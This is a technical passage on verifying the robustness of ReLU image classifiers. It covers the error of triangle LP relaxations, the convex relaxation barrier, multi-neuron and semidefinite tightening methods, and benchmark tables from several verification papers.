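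Chiu and colleagues address a source of error that optimising the slopes cannot remove. α-CROWN's lines must hold for every combination of pre-activations within their separate bounds. In the running example, s1 and s2 each have bounds of −2 and 2, so these combinations form a square that includes the point (2, 2), where z1 + z2 = 4. But the inputs can produce only pairs with |s1| + |s2| ≤ 2, which form a diamond with half the square's area. On the diamond, z1 + z2 ≤ 2, so a bound that only has to hold there can be exact.

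Affine-image SDP-CROWN uses the weights to describe the set that the pre-activations can reach, instead of relying only on a range for each unit. It then optimises both the slope and the height of the linear bound over this smaller set. Doing this exactly would require semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming that takes much more computation, so the method uses a simpler sufficient condition that runs on a GPU.

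The benefit is largest when the input region is a ball, which limits the Euclidean length of a perturbation rather than the change in each pixel. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so separate ranges fit the ball poorly. The table shows results on one CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, with perturbations of length up to 32/255. Counterexamples found by an attack show that at most 63.5% of the images can be verified.

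| Method | Share of images verified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| Earlier SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8.0 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | 39.5% | 24.6 s |
| β-CROWN, with case splitting | 12.5% | 122.2 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN, with case splitting | 49% | 49.1 s |

On this network, the better relaxation verified about three times as many images without case splitting as β-CROWN did with case splitting, in a fifth of the time. These results do not carry over directly to the boxes around images used elsewhere in verification, because separate ranges for each variable describe a box of inputs exactly and lose accuracy only after the first weighted sums.

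## How far the triangle bound lies from the true value

No two-line method can give a tighter bound than the triangle LP when both use the same l and u, so the error of every such method is at least as large as the LP's. In the running example, the LP's maximum is 3 and the network's is 2. On trained networks, the error is often so large that the LP cannot certify many images that the network classifies correctly throughout the region.

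### How the error arises and spreads

The LP gives each undetermined unit its own triangle, ignoring the other units. In the running example, it therefore covers the whole square of pairs (s1, s2) instead of the diamond that the inputs can reach. Chiu and colleagues use "geometric loss" for the error caused by replacing the reachable pre-activations with a larger, simpler set. In this example, geometric loss accounts for the whole error of 1.

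The triangle relaxation's error in one layer carries over to later layers. Suppose a second hidden layer has pre-activations s3 = y − 1 and s4 = y, and the network returns w = z3 − z4/2. Since y lies between 0 and 2, the fourth unit is always active, so w = max(0, y − 1) − y/2, which never exceeds 0.

The LP for the first layer lets y reach 3, so the verifier computes an upper bound of 2 for s3 when the true one is 1. The third unit's upper edge is then z3 ≤ 2y/3 instead of z3 ≤ y/2, which gives

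w ≤ 2y/3 − y/2 = y/6

At y = 2, which the network can produce, the LP allows w to be 1/3, and all of that error comes from the wider triangle. The LP also allows y = 3, which no input produces, and this raises its maximum to 1/2. With the true bounds of −1 and 1 on s3, the LP's maximum would have been 0, even with the first layer still relaxed.

Salman and colleagues list the same sources of error: each unit in a layer has its own separate range, each bound depends on earlier bounds that are already loose, and every undetermined unit adds a small error. They expect the looseness from earlier bounds to matter most in very deep or recurrent networks.

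### Measurements on trained networks

In 2019, Salman and colleagues solved the LPs exactly to test whether fast verifiers were inaccurate because of their shortcuts or because of the triangle relaxation itself. This took 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. For each image, they solved two LPs per hidden unit to get l and u, layer by layer, and then one LP per rival class. No choice of slopes in α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than this procedure, because every layer already has the tightest bounds that the earlier triangles allow.

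They compared the result with Wong and Kolter's one-pass dual method, and with a version that used this method for the hidden units and solved only the final LPs exactly. The networks classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Two were fully connected, one with a single hidden layer of 500 units and the other with two of 100 units each. The rest were convolutional networks of various widths and depths. Training was normal, adversarial (on examples found by PGD) or certified (minimising a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's bound).

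The table gives their results for robust error on MNIST. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some change of at most ε per pixel. The MILP solver of Tjeng and colleagues gives a lower and an upper bound, which agree if it finishes within its one-hour time limit. All rows are for the network with two hidden layers, except the one marked "one layer".

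| Training | ε | Test error | PGD (lower bound) | MILP | Triangle LP (upper bound) | Wong and Kolter (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
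| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Adversarial, one layer | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
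| Certified | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

For the two-layer network with adversarial training at ε = 0.1, the true robust error is at most 34.37%, but the triangle LP proves only a bound of 61.59%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the MILP solver proved robustness and the LP could not. Solving the LPs exactly improved on Wong and Kolter's bound by less than 10 percentage points. Most of the error therefore comes from the triangle relaxation and would remain even if a fast method matched the LP exactly.

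A large error can arise even with one hidden layer. The LP's figure for the network with one hidden layer is at least 29 points too high, although its input region is a box, so the bounds on every hidden unit are exact and no slack passes from one relaxed layer to the next. We can learn little about the triangle from the results for normal training at ε = 0.05, because the solver ran out of time on so many images that the true error could be anywhere from 53% to 94%.

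A second experiment measured the smallest harmful perturbation on ten images from each dataset. On the MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the smallest perturbation that PGD found was typically 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the triangle LP could certify. With certified training, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for every type of training. In the running example, the ratio for the reference input (0.25, 0) was 0.5/0.375, or about 1.3.

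These ratios may overstate the LP's error, since PGD can miss smaller harmful perturbations. The sample is also small, at ten images. Networks with random, untrained weights gave similar results, so normal training does not create the gap.

### Why the dual of the exact problem does not help

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed keeping the ReLU exact and penalizing violations of the equations that connect the layers, as in the earlier example with multipliers of ½. Salman and colleagues proved that even the best multipliers only match the triangle LP's bound.

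For ReLU networks, the reason is fairly simple. Once the prices are fixed, the problem splits into a separate one for each unit, which is to choose s between l and u so as to maximise

p·max(0, s) − q·s

where p and q depend on the prices. This is a linear function of the pair (s, z), maximised over the pairs that the ReLU can produce. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, so replacing the ReLU's graph with the triangle leaves the maximum unchanged.

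In the earlier example, the multipliers are p = 1 and q = ½, and the maximum is 1 over both the ReLU's graph and the triangle. The two maxima are equal for any other multipliers too, so the tightest bound the multipliers can give is the optimum of the triangle LP's dual. By strong duality, this optimum equals the LP's maximum.

The theorem covers other activation functions too, under a few assumptions:

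- The input region is convex, and both methods use the same l and u.
- Each layer is "non-interactive", a condition under which an upper and a lower bound on each output are enough to describe the layer's convex hull. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers qualify, and so does max pooling if its windows do not overlap.
- The functions that bound each activation have limited steepness between l and u. The triangle's sides have slopes between 0 and 1, so it always meets this condition.

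Salman and colleagues call the resulting limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to methods that relax each nonlinear layer separately over a box of pre-activations, so it does not cover semidefinite relaxations or Anderson and colleagues' convex hulls over a unit's separate inputs.

### Whether a different network could avoid the error

Different networks can compute the same function, and the triangle bound depends on which one the verifier is given. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that for some functions of one input there is a network on which the triangle is exact, but that this is not true in general for functions of several inputs.

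Every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a ReLU network on which the triangle relaxation is exact. One example is the earlier network for |x1|, max(0, x1) + max(0, −x1). A convex function with k bends needs one ReLU per bend, and each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend if the linear term is adjusted to match. The triangle is exact on all 2^k resulting networks. Every monotone piecewise linear function of one input also has such a network. Baader and colleagues leave open whether the remaining piecewise linear functions of one input do.

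With two inputs, the triangle already fails on max(x1, x2). The simplest network for this function is x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, so the upper edge gives

output ≤ x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

The true maximum is 1. The theorem is that no finite ReLU network for max(x1, x2), however large, has exact triangle bounds on every input box. The proof reduces any such network to the simple one:

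1. A finite network has finitely many places where a unit changes phase. Somewhere on the line x1 = x2, there is therefore a point with a small box around it in which every unit either keeps its phase or changes it exactly on that line. If the box is small enough, interval arithmetic shows this too.
2. Inside the box, all the undetermined units in the first hidden layer depend on the same quantity, x1 − x2. One linear term plus one ReLU can replace any weighted sum of them, and the triangle bounds do not get looser.
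3. The same replacement works when a later ReLU takes such a sum as its input. The layers therefore collapse one by one, until the network has the form b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + a·max(0, x1 − x2).
4. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), and the calculation above shows that its bound is not exact.

The qualifier "on every input box" matters because the error depends on both the box and the network. On a box with sides of length r along the line x1 = x2, the simple network's bound is r/2 too high, so the error shrinks with the box. For any one box, there is also a network whose bound is exact. If the simple network outputs f, a network that returns 1 − max(0, 1 − f) computes the same function for inputs between 0 and 1, because f never exceeds 1 there. The added unit's output cannot be negative, so the triangle LP gives an upper bound of exactly 1. This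 does not help a verifier, which would need to know the true maximum to build the network, and the error returns on smaller boxes.

The theorem also does not cover hulls that use a unit's separate inputs, which Baader and colleagues classify as multi-neuron relaxations. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that such a hull adds the constraint z ≤ 1 − x2 for the simple network. The upper bound on the output x2 + z is then 1, which is its true maximum.

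Such hulls can still give loose bounds on other networks, even when a single hull covers an entire layer. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the first layer's possible outputs (u1, u2) include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The true minimum is 1. Any convex set that contains the first layer's outputs also contains the midpoint, where the expression is 0, so a method that relaxes one layer at a time cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

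Mao and colleagues also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network on which whole-layer hulls are exact. They present this as something single-unit relaxations cannot do. The comparison is uneven because they fix one input region and add clipping units much like the one above, while Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box. On one fixed box, the triangle can also be exact for max(x1, x2), as the clipped network shows.

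### What training changes

Certified training makes the gap much smaller. It minimises a loss computed from a relaxed bound, so it favours weights for which that bound is accurate. Networks trained this way also tend to have fewer undetermined units, as in the earlier comparison by Tjeng and colleagues.

In the results of Salman and colleagues at ε = 0.1, the triangle LP's bound on robust error is 2.8 percentage points above the true value for the network with certified training, and at least 27 points above it for the network with adversarial training. The network with certified training is also more robust, with a true robust error of 14.45%, compared with at least 16.25% for the other. However, its test error is higher, at 4.09%, compared with 3.33% for adversarial training and 2.05% for normal training.

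With certified training at radius ε = 0.3, the LP bound is within about a third of a percentage point of the true value, but the network misclassifies 39% of unmodified digits. That error rate rises to 68% at ε = 0.4.

A relaxation can be useful in training even if it is loose on ordinary networks. Baader and colleagues note that the best certified training methods at the time of their paper relied on interval arithmetic, the loosest relaxation, although training this way also severely reduces accuracy. They cite earlier work suggesting that tighter relaxations do worse because they make the training loss harder to minimise.

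### The gap in 2026

The triangle LP's bound is fixed for a given network and region, so the figures from 2019 still hold for those networks. Recent papers rarely solve the full LP, but they show how far fast linear bounds can be from the true value.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, tested an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation certified 12.31% of the images. A semidefinite relaxation certified 86.15%, but took about five and a half hours per image. PGD found no counterexample for 90%. The linear relaxation therefore failed to certify about 74% of the images even though they were provably robust.

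This is probably an extreme case. The network was trained with a semidefinite bound, so its training was not designed to make the linear bound accurate. Maleki and colleagues also do not report solving the triangle LP exactly, which might have certified more images. For Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained network of the same shape, solving the LP exactly raised the certified share from 32.5% to 39.9%.

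The gap is often even larger when the input region is a ball instead of a box. Chiu and colleagues tested 14 networks, some from Salman and colleagues' study. α-CROWN verified between 0% and 24.5% of the images, depending on the network, while attacks found no adversarial example for between 47% and 98.5%. On a small convolutional MNIST network with adversarial training, α-CROWN verified none of the images, and their own method with case splitting verified 96.5%. They describe bound propagation as highly effective for boxes.

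For networks with certified training, the remaining gap is small, at least for verifiers stronger than the triangle. Maleki and colleagues tested such networks at radii no larger than those used in training. Their second-order cone relaxation, which adds constraints on products of variables to the triangles, came within 7 percentage points of the upper bound from PGD attacks on every network. On one CIFAR-10 network, it certified 39.5% of the images, exactly the share that PGD could not break, but that network classified only 54% of the unmodified images correctly. The paper's MNIST results are less useful for judging how much accuracy is lost, because it lists identical accuracies for networks trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, which would be a surprising coincidence.

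The gap may not stay small beyond the training radius. Two of the MNIST networks were trained at ε = 0.1, where the same relaxation certified over 94% of the images. At ε = 0.15, it certified only 8% and 7%, while PGD attacks failed on 32% and 34%.

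## Tightening a bound that is too loose

When the triangle LP's bound is too high to prove a property, a verifier can tighten the relaxation before splitting cases. For fixed l and u, the triangle is already the smallest convex set in s and z that contains the ReLU. The verifier therefore has to compute tighter values of l and u, or add constraints that involve other variables, such as the unit's own inputs or the outputs of neighbouring units.

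### Better bounds on the pre-activations

The LP that bounds the network's output can also bound a hidden unit. The verifier keeps the constraints for the layers before that unit, maximises s to get u, and minimises s to get l. As with back-substitution, the verifier has to work layer by layer, but the LPs within a layer are independent, so they can run in parallel.

Suppose the running example had a second hidden layer containing a unit with pre-activation s3 = z1 + z2 − 3.5. Interval arithmetic gives s3 a range of −3.5 to 0.5, which leaves the unit undetermined. The LP's maximum for z1 + z2 is 3, so the upper bound u is −0.5. The unit is therefore always inactive, and z3 = 0 replaces its triangle. With a bias of −2.5, the LP would give u = 0.5 and leave the unit undetermined, although the true maximum of s3 is −0.5.

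Solving two LPs for every unit is often unnecessary. Tjeng and colleagues order the available methods from fastest to slowest and apply them to each unit as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound. If it is zero or less, stop, because the unit is inactive.
2. Compute a lower bound. If it is zero or more, stop, because the unit is active.
3. Otherwise, repeat both steps with the next method, keeping the best bounds so far.

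For s3, interval arithmetic cannot show that the unit is always active or always inactive. The first LP gives an upper bound of u = −0.5, which proves that the unit is always inactive, so the verifier can skip the second LP. A unit with pre-activation y + 1 needs no LP because interval arithmetic already gives it a lower bound of 1.

Stopping early does not weaken the final encoding, because neither z = 0 nor z = s contains l or u. The unit may keep a loose range, which can make interval arithmetic less accurate in the next layer. But any unit that interval arithmetic leaves undetermined there still goes to the LP.

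Tjeng and colleagues tested the rule on the digit classifier that took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. When they skipped interval arithmetic and went straight to LPs, computing the bounds took 7.7 seconds on average instead of 3.4. The main search took about 0.1 seconds either way and examined the same number of cases on average, so the rule roughly halved the total time.

### Bounds that hold only for counterexamples

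In the running example, these LPs cannot improve the bound of 3 on y because the only undetermined units are in the first layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact. Ehlers gets tighter bounds by adding the violated property to the LP before minimising and maximising each variable.

Suppose the verifier wants to prove that y stays below 2.5, so it adds y ≥ 2.5.

1. The triangles' upper edges give y ≤ x1 + 2, so a counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5.
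2. With x2 between −1 and 1, both s1 and s2 are then at least −0.5. Their upper bounds remain 2.
3. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the upper edge becomes z ≤ 0.8s + 0.4 for each unit.
4. Adding the new edges gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

The new LP is infeasible, which proves the property that the original LP could not.

Ehlers suggests repeating the process, because tighter bounds give smaller triangles, which may tighten the bounds again. For the threshold 2.2, the first round gives x1 ≥ 0.2, the second x1 ≥ 0.74 and the third x1 ≥ 0.98, after which the LP is infeasible. In this network, enough rounds will prove y < t for any t above 2. However, each round requires solving two LPs per variable, and the rounds must be redone for each threshold.

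The bounds from this procedure hold for every counterexample, but not for every input. For instance, at (−1, −1), s1 is −2, which is below the new lower bound of −0.5. Excluding that input is harmless here because its output is 0, which satisfies y < 2.5. But if the verifier reused the bounds for another property, it could exclude real counterexamples, as a big-M encoding does when M is too small. The figure of 2.4 shows only that assuming y ≥ 2.5 leads to a contradiction, and is not a proven bound on y over the whole square.

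These bounds can also cause errors in the earlier encoding test, which fixes an input, drops the property and checks whether the constraints have a solution. With l = −0.5, the test would fail at (−1, −1) even though the encoding is valid for its purpose. A verifier should therefore store these bounds with the property that produced them.

### Using the inputs of each unit

The triangle limits z in terms of s alone, but s is usually a sum of several inputs, and the same sum can come from very different points. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.5) for inputs between 0 and 1. Its pre-activation lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the triangle's upper edge is

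z ≤ (x1 + x2)/4

At the input (1, 0), this allows z = 0.25, although the unit outputs 0. The convex hull of the unit's graph in x1, x2 and z allows only z = 0 there, because (1, 0) is a corner of the square and so is not an average of other inputs. The inequalities z ≤ x1/2 and z ≤ x2/2 both hold for every input, and the triangle's edge is their average. At (1, 0), the inequality z ≤ x2/2 excludes the spurious value.

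The error can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a unit adds n inputs, each between −1 and 1, where n is even. When the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the triangle allows z = n/2, while the hull allows only z = 0. The spurious pair (0, 1) in the running example is the case n = 2.

#### The inequalities that describe the hull

Let pj = wj·vj be the contribution of input j to the pre-activation, and let bottomj and topj be the smallest and largest values of pj. In the relaxed encoding, δ is the share of the average that comes from the active phase. The output z is then the active share of all the contributions, plus bδ for the bias b. Two upper limits apply to the active share of pj:

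- topj·δ, because pj never exceeds topj
- pj − bottomj(1 − δ), because the inactive share accounts for at least bottomj(1 − δ)

Choosing one of these limits for each input and adding their sum to bδ gives a valid upper limit on z. With n inputs there are 2^n ways to choose. Choosing the first limit for every input gives z ≤ uδ, and choosing the second for every input gives z ≤ s − l(1 − δ). These two of the 2^n inequalities are the upper limits in the big-M encoding.

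Anderson and colleagues prove that the whole family, together with z ≥ s, z ≥ 0 and the range of each input, gives an ideal encoding of one ReLU over a box. Eliminating δ from its LP relaxation therefore gives exactly the convex hull. They also prove that none of the inequalities is redundant if the unit is undetermined.

A unit with 100 inputs has about 10^30 of these inequalities, too many to list, but the verifier can add them as needed. It solves the LP, looks for an inequality that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. Finding the most violated inequality is known as the separation problem. For each input, the verifier computes both limits at the current solution and picks the smaller, so the time grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

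In the running example, suppose the LP returns the input (1, 1) with z1 = 2, z2 = 1 and δ2 = ½. For the second unit, the contributions are x1 = 1 and −x2 = −1, and each ranges from −1 to 1.

| Contribution | topj·δ | pj − bottomj(1 − δ) | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | ½ | 1½ | ½ |
| −x2 = −1 | ½ | −½ | −½ |

The smaller limits add up to 0, but z2 is 1, so the solution violates the inequality. The inequality is z2 ≤ δ2 + (−x2 + 1 − δ2), which simplifies to the earlier cut z2 ≤ 1 − x2.

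Adding this inequality does not yet lower the bound, because the LP can still reach 3 at (1, −1) with z1 = 1 and z2 = 2. There, the same procedure gives z1 ≤ 1 + x2. The two new inequalities add up to

z1 + z2 ≤ 2

which is the true maximum. A verifier that stopped after one round because the bound had not improved would have missed it.

Anderson and colleagues give similar results for inputs that represent categories. For example, one position in a DNA sequence can be encoded as four inputs, exactly one of which is 1. The relaxation requires these inputs to be non-negative and add up to 1. This allows a smaller set of values than a box does, so the resulting inequalities can be tighter. Separation still takes linear time.

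#### What the inequalities do for an exact search

Anderson and colleagues tested the inequalities in an exact MILP search on digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs. They used 100 images per network, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 and limited each problem to 30 minutes. One network had standard training, and the other was trained with a penalty on large weights. Bounds alone fixed the phase of an average of 28% of the ReLUs in the first network and 73% in the second.

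| Encoding | Typical time, standard training | Typical time, with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new inequalities | 174 s | 9 s |
| Big-M with the solver's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Hull with extra copies of the inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |

These times are a form of geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow problems. On the network with standard training, the search was about seven times faster with the new inequalities than with the solver's own cuts. This probably understates the benefit, because 79 of the 100 searches with the solver's own cuts hit the time limit and counted as 1,800 seconds.

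The formulation in the last row describes the same hull without a long list of inequalities. It splits each input of a unit into an active and an inactive part, which requires an extra variable for every connection in the network. A layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each would need 10,000 extra variables. The relaxation of each unit is equally tight, but the larger LPs made the search slower.

#### Using the hull without a 0–1 variable

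Back-substitution works with s, z and the inputs, so it cannot directly use an inequality that contains δ. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same hull using only a unit's inputs and output. For the first unit in the running example, this description has two upper limits, z1 ≤ 1 + x1 and z1 ≤ 1 + x2. The triangle's upper edge is again their average. The number of upper limits can still grow exponentially, but a linear-time procedure finds the lowest one at a given input.

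They built two verifiers on this result. OptC2V starts from the triangle LP and adds violated inequalities in three rounds, for each bound that it computes. FastC2V avoids the LP solver:

1. It computes a bound by back-substitution, using the usual upper and lower lines.
2. It takes the input at which the substituted expression is highest and works forward through the lines to get a value for every hidden unit.
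3. Where a value lies above the hull, it replaces that unit's upper line with the violated inequality.
4. It repeats the back-substitution with the new lines and keeps the better of the two bounds.

In the running example, step 1 gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is highest at x1 = 1 for any x2. If the verifier picks x2 = 0, both units violate the hull, and the replacements z1 ≤ 1 + x2 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2 immediately give the exact bound of 2. If it picks x2 = 1, only the second unit's line changes, and the bound stays at 3 until another iteration replaces the first unit's line too. The implementation that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested runs only one iteration, so its result can depend on such choices.

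The table shows how many images each method verified, with the average time per image in brackets. For each network, the images are the first 1,000 in the test set, excluding those that the network misclassified. "6 × 100" means six layers of 100 units. "Triangle LP" solves LPs for the hidden units as well as for the output. The last row counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample.

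| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100 | MNIST, 9 × 200 | MNIST, small convolutional | MNIST, large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle LP | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
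| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| Upper limit from attacks | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LP on every network in the table except the large convolutional one. On the 9 × 200 network, it also took about a fiftieth of the time. So even one upper and one lower line per unit can beat the triangle LP if the lines use the unit's separate inputs.

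OptC2V verified more than twice as many images as the triangle LP on the 6 × 100 network, but roughly half of the images that resisted attack remained unverified. It took between 1.2 and 4.1 times as long as the triangle LP. The paper's text gives 2.7 as the top of that range, which does not match its reported times for the large convolutional network.

### Grouping the inputs

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, 2021) introduced a compromise between the big-M encoding and the full hull. The method divides a unit's inputs into N groups and treats each group's total contribution as a single input. Each upper limit comes from choosing either topj·δ or pj − bottomj(1 − δ) for each group, so there are 2^N upper limits. Alternatively, N extra variables per unit describe the same relaxation.

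The formulation is the big-M encoding when all inputs are in one group and the convex hull when each input has its own group. Merging two groups always loosens the relaxation if the bounds on the groups come from interval arithmetic.

The choice of groups can matter as much as their number. For example, a unit that adds four inputs, each between −1 and 1, outputs 0 at (1, −1, 1, −1), but the triangle allows up to 2. If the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, both contributions are 0 and the relaxation still allows up to 2. If the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the contributions are 2 and −2, and the relaxation allows only 0. At (1, 1, −1, −1) the results are reversed, so neither grouping is better for every input.

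Tsay and colleagues suggest grouping inputs with similar weights, so that no input dominates its group. If inputs with weights of 1 and 100 share a group, the bounds on that group give very little information about the input with weight 1. This rule doesn't help in choosing between the groupings in the example above, because all the weights there are equal.

The verifier can also solve LPs to bound each group, which takes 2N LPs per unit. These bounds can capture dependencies between inputs that separate ranges leave out. In the running example, separate ranges for z1 and z2 allow their sum to reach 4, while solving an LP for the two as one group gives an upper bound of 3. The hull over separate inputs is the tightest relaxation only when the verifier has no information about those inputs beyond their separate ranges.

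In tests on three optimisation tasks, including robustness verification, the grouped encodings solved 25% more problems within an hour than the big-M encoding. On solved problems, they were 2.2 times faster on average. Tsay and colleagues argue that such encodings are useful because finding cuts during the search also takes time. They cite earlier work that got its best results by adding cuts at fewer than 0.025% of the cases in the search.

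The 0–1 variable changes meaning between the paper's formulas, so anyone implementing the method should check it in each one. A value of 1 means inactive in the version with extra variables and active in the version without them.

### Relaxing several units together

Even the hull of each unit over its inputs treats the units separately. In the running example, if the objective is y − x1 instead of y, the true maximum is 1. But at the input (0, 0), the hulls of the two units allow z1 = z2 = 1, which gives 2, the same bound as the triangle LP. As with the triangles, the units can average over different inputs, here (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for the first and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the second.

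A joint relaxation requires both units to use the same average. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, calls its version k-ReLU, where k is the number of units in a group. Its worked example happens to use the same two hidden units as the running example.

The inputs can only produce pairs (s1, s2) in the diamond |s1| + |s2| ≤ 2. For a ReLU, 2z − s equals |s|, because it is s when s is positive and −s when s is negative. Substituting this into the diamond's inequality gives

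2·z1 + 2·z2 − s1 − s2 ≤ 2

This linear constraint links both units. Since s1 + s2 = 2·x1, it simplifies to y ≤ x1 + 1, which gives exact upper bounds of 2 on y and 1 on y − x1.

One passage in the paper gives a side of the diamond as s1 − s2 ≤ −2, which would restrict the inputs to the edge x2 = −1. The figure beside it shows the correct constraint, s1 − s2 ≤ 2.

#### How k-ReLU finds such constraints

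A general verifier cannot rely on a convenient identity, so it derives the joint constraints in four steps:

1. Put the undetermined units of a layer into groups of k, with units that have large triangles grouped together.
2. For each group, bound every sum in which each pre-activation has coefficient −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 inequalities, or eight for a pair.
3. Split the resulting set of pre-activations into one piece for each of the 2^k phase patterns. Within each piece, every output is linear.
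4. Compute the convex hull of the pieces and add its inequalities to the LP.

For the two units here, step 2 gives the diamond and step 3 divides it into four triangles. The work grows quickly with k, and five units need 242 inequalities and 32 pieces. Singh and colleagues therefore handle groups of five by computing the hulls of all ten subsets of three units and combining their inequalities. The result is looser than the hull for all five but much faster to compute.

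On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 units, relaxing units in pairs instead of singly reduced the volume of the box that bounds the ten outputs by a factor of about nine million, and relaxing them in triples reduced it by a factor of 1.5 billion. These factors exaggerate the change because volume multiplies the reductions along all ten dimensions. On average, the sides of the box became about five times shorter with pairs and eight times shorter with triples.

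On the first 100 images for a small convolutional network, the kPoly verifier verified 20 when it relaxed units one at a time and 35 when it relaxed them in groups. Random groups verified 34, so the rule for choosing groups made almost no difference on this network. On networks already trained for robustness, kPoly verified between 2 and 40 more images than DeepPoly, out of several hundred.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared kPoly with their own methods on seven networks. Their OptC2V method verified more images than kPoly on five of them, including 436 against 347 on the small convolutional MNIST network, while kPoly verified slightly more on the other two. Small differences between the papers' results mean little, because their DeepPoly results differ by 59 images on one network. For the fully connected networks, kPoly also used an exact MILP encoding to improve some early bounds,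 so its gain there does not come only from its joint constraints. The two methods use different information, and a verifier could combine them.

#### Cuts that link the phases

Some dependencies are easiest to express with the 0–1 variables. Suppose both units in the running example had a bias of −1.5. Then s1 + s2 = 2·x1 − 3, which is always negative, so the units can never be active together. Every run of the network therefore satisfies

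δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1

The triangle LP for this network gives y ≤ 0.75. Each unit has an upper bound of 0.5, so z1 ≤ 0.5·δ1 and z2 ≤ 0.5·δ2. Adding these and using the cut gives y ≤ 0.5, the true maximum.

The verifier by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, described earlier, can use cuts of this kind. Unlike k-ReLU, it does not have to compute a convex hull for each group of units.

### How far tightening can go

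The tightest convex relaxation of a whole layer of n undetermined units is the convex hull of up to 2^n pieces, so the work of computing it grows exponentially with n, as it does for listing the phase patterns. Even with these hulls, the bound may still be too loose, as the earlier example from Mao and colleagues showed.

Optimising over the convex hull of the entire network's input-output pairs would always give exact bounds, because a linear objective has the same maximum over a set as over its hull. But doing this for every network is as hard as the original verification problem, which is NP-hard. No tightening method can therefore close the whole gap for every network in polynomial time unless P = NP.

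### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way to link units is to describe each ReLU by z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and the quadratic equation z(z − s) = 0, which forces either z or z − s to be zero. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable, which makes the quadratic equations linear, and arranges the new variables in a matrix M. When the entries of M are the actual products from a run of the network, aᵀMa ≥ 0 for every vector a. The relaxation keeps this condition, called positive semidefiniteness, but does not require the entries to be actual products. Entries such as the one for z1·z2 connect units that the triangle LP treats separately. In the running example, with the box written as x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1, the relaxation's maximum is 1 + √2 (about 2.41). This bound proves y ≤ 2.5 but is still above the true maximum of 2.

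A doubly non-negative relaxation also requires each entry that stands for a product of non-negative quantities to be non-negative. At the optimum above, the value for (z1 − s1)(1 + x2) is about −0.29, although neither factor can be negative. Requiring this product to be non-negative excludes that optimum and lowers the bound further.

The drawback is that the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of variables. In the test by Maleki and colleagues, shown in the last row of the table below, a semidefinite relaxation took hours per image.

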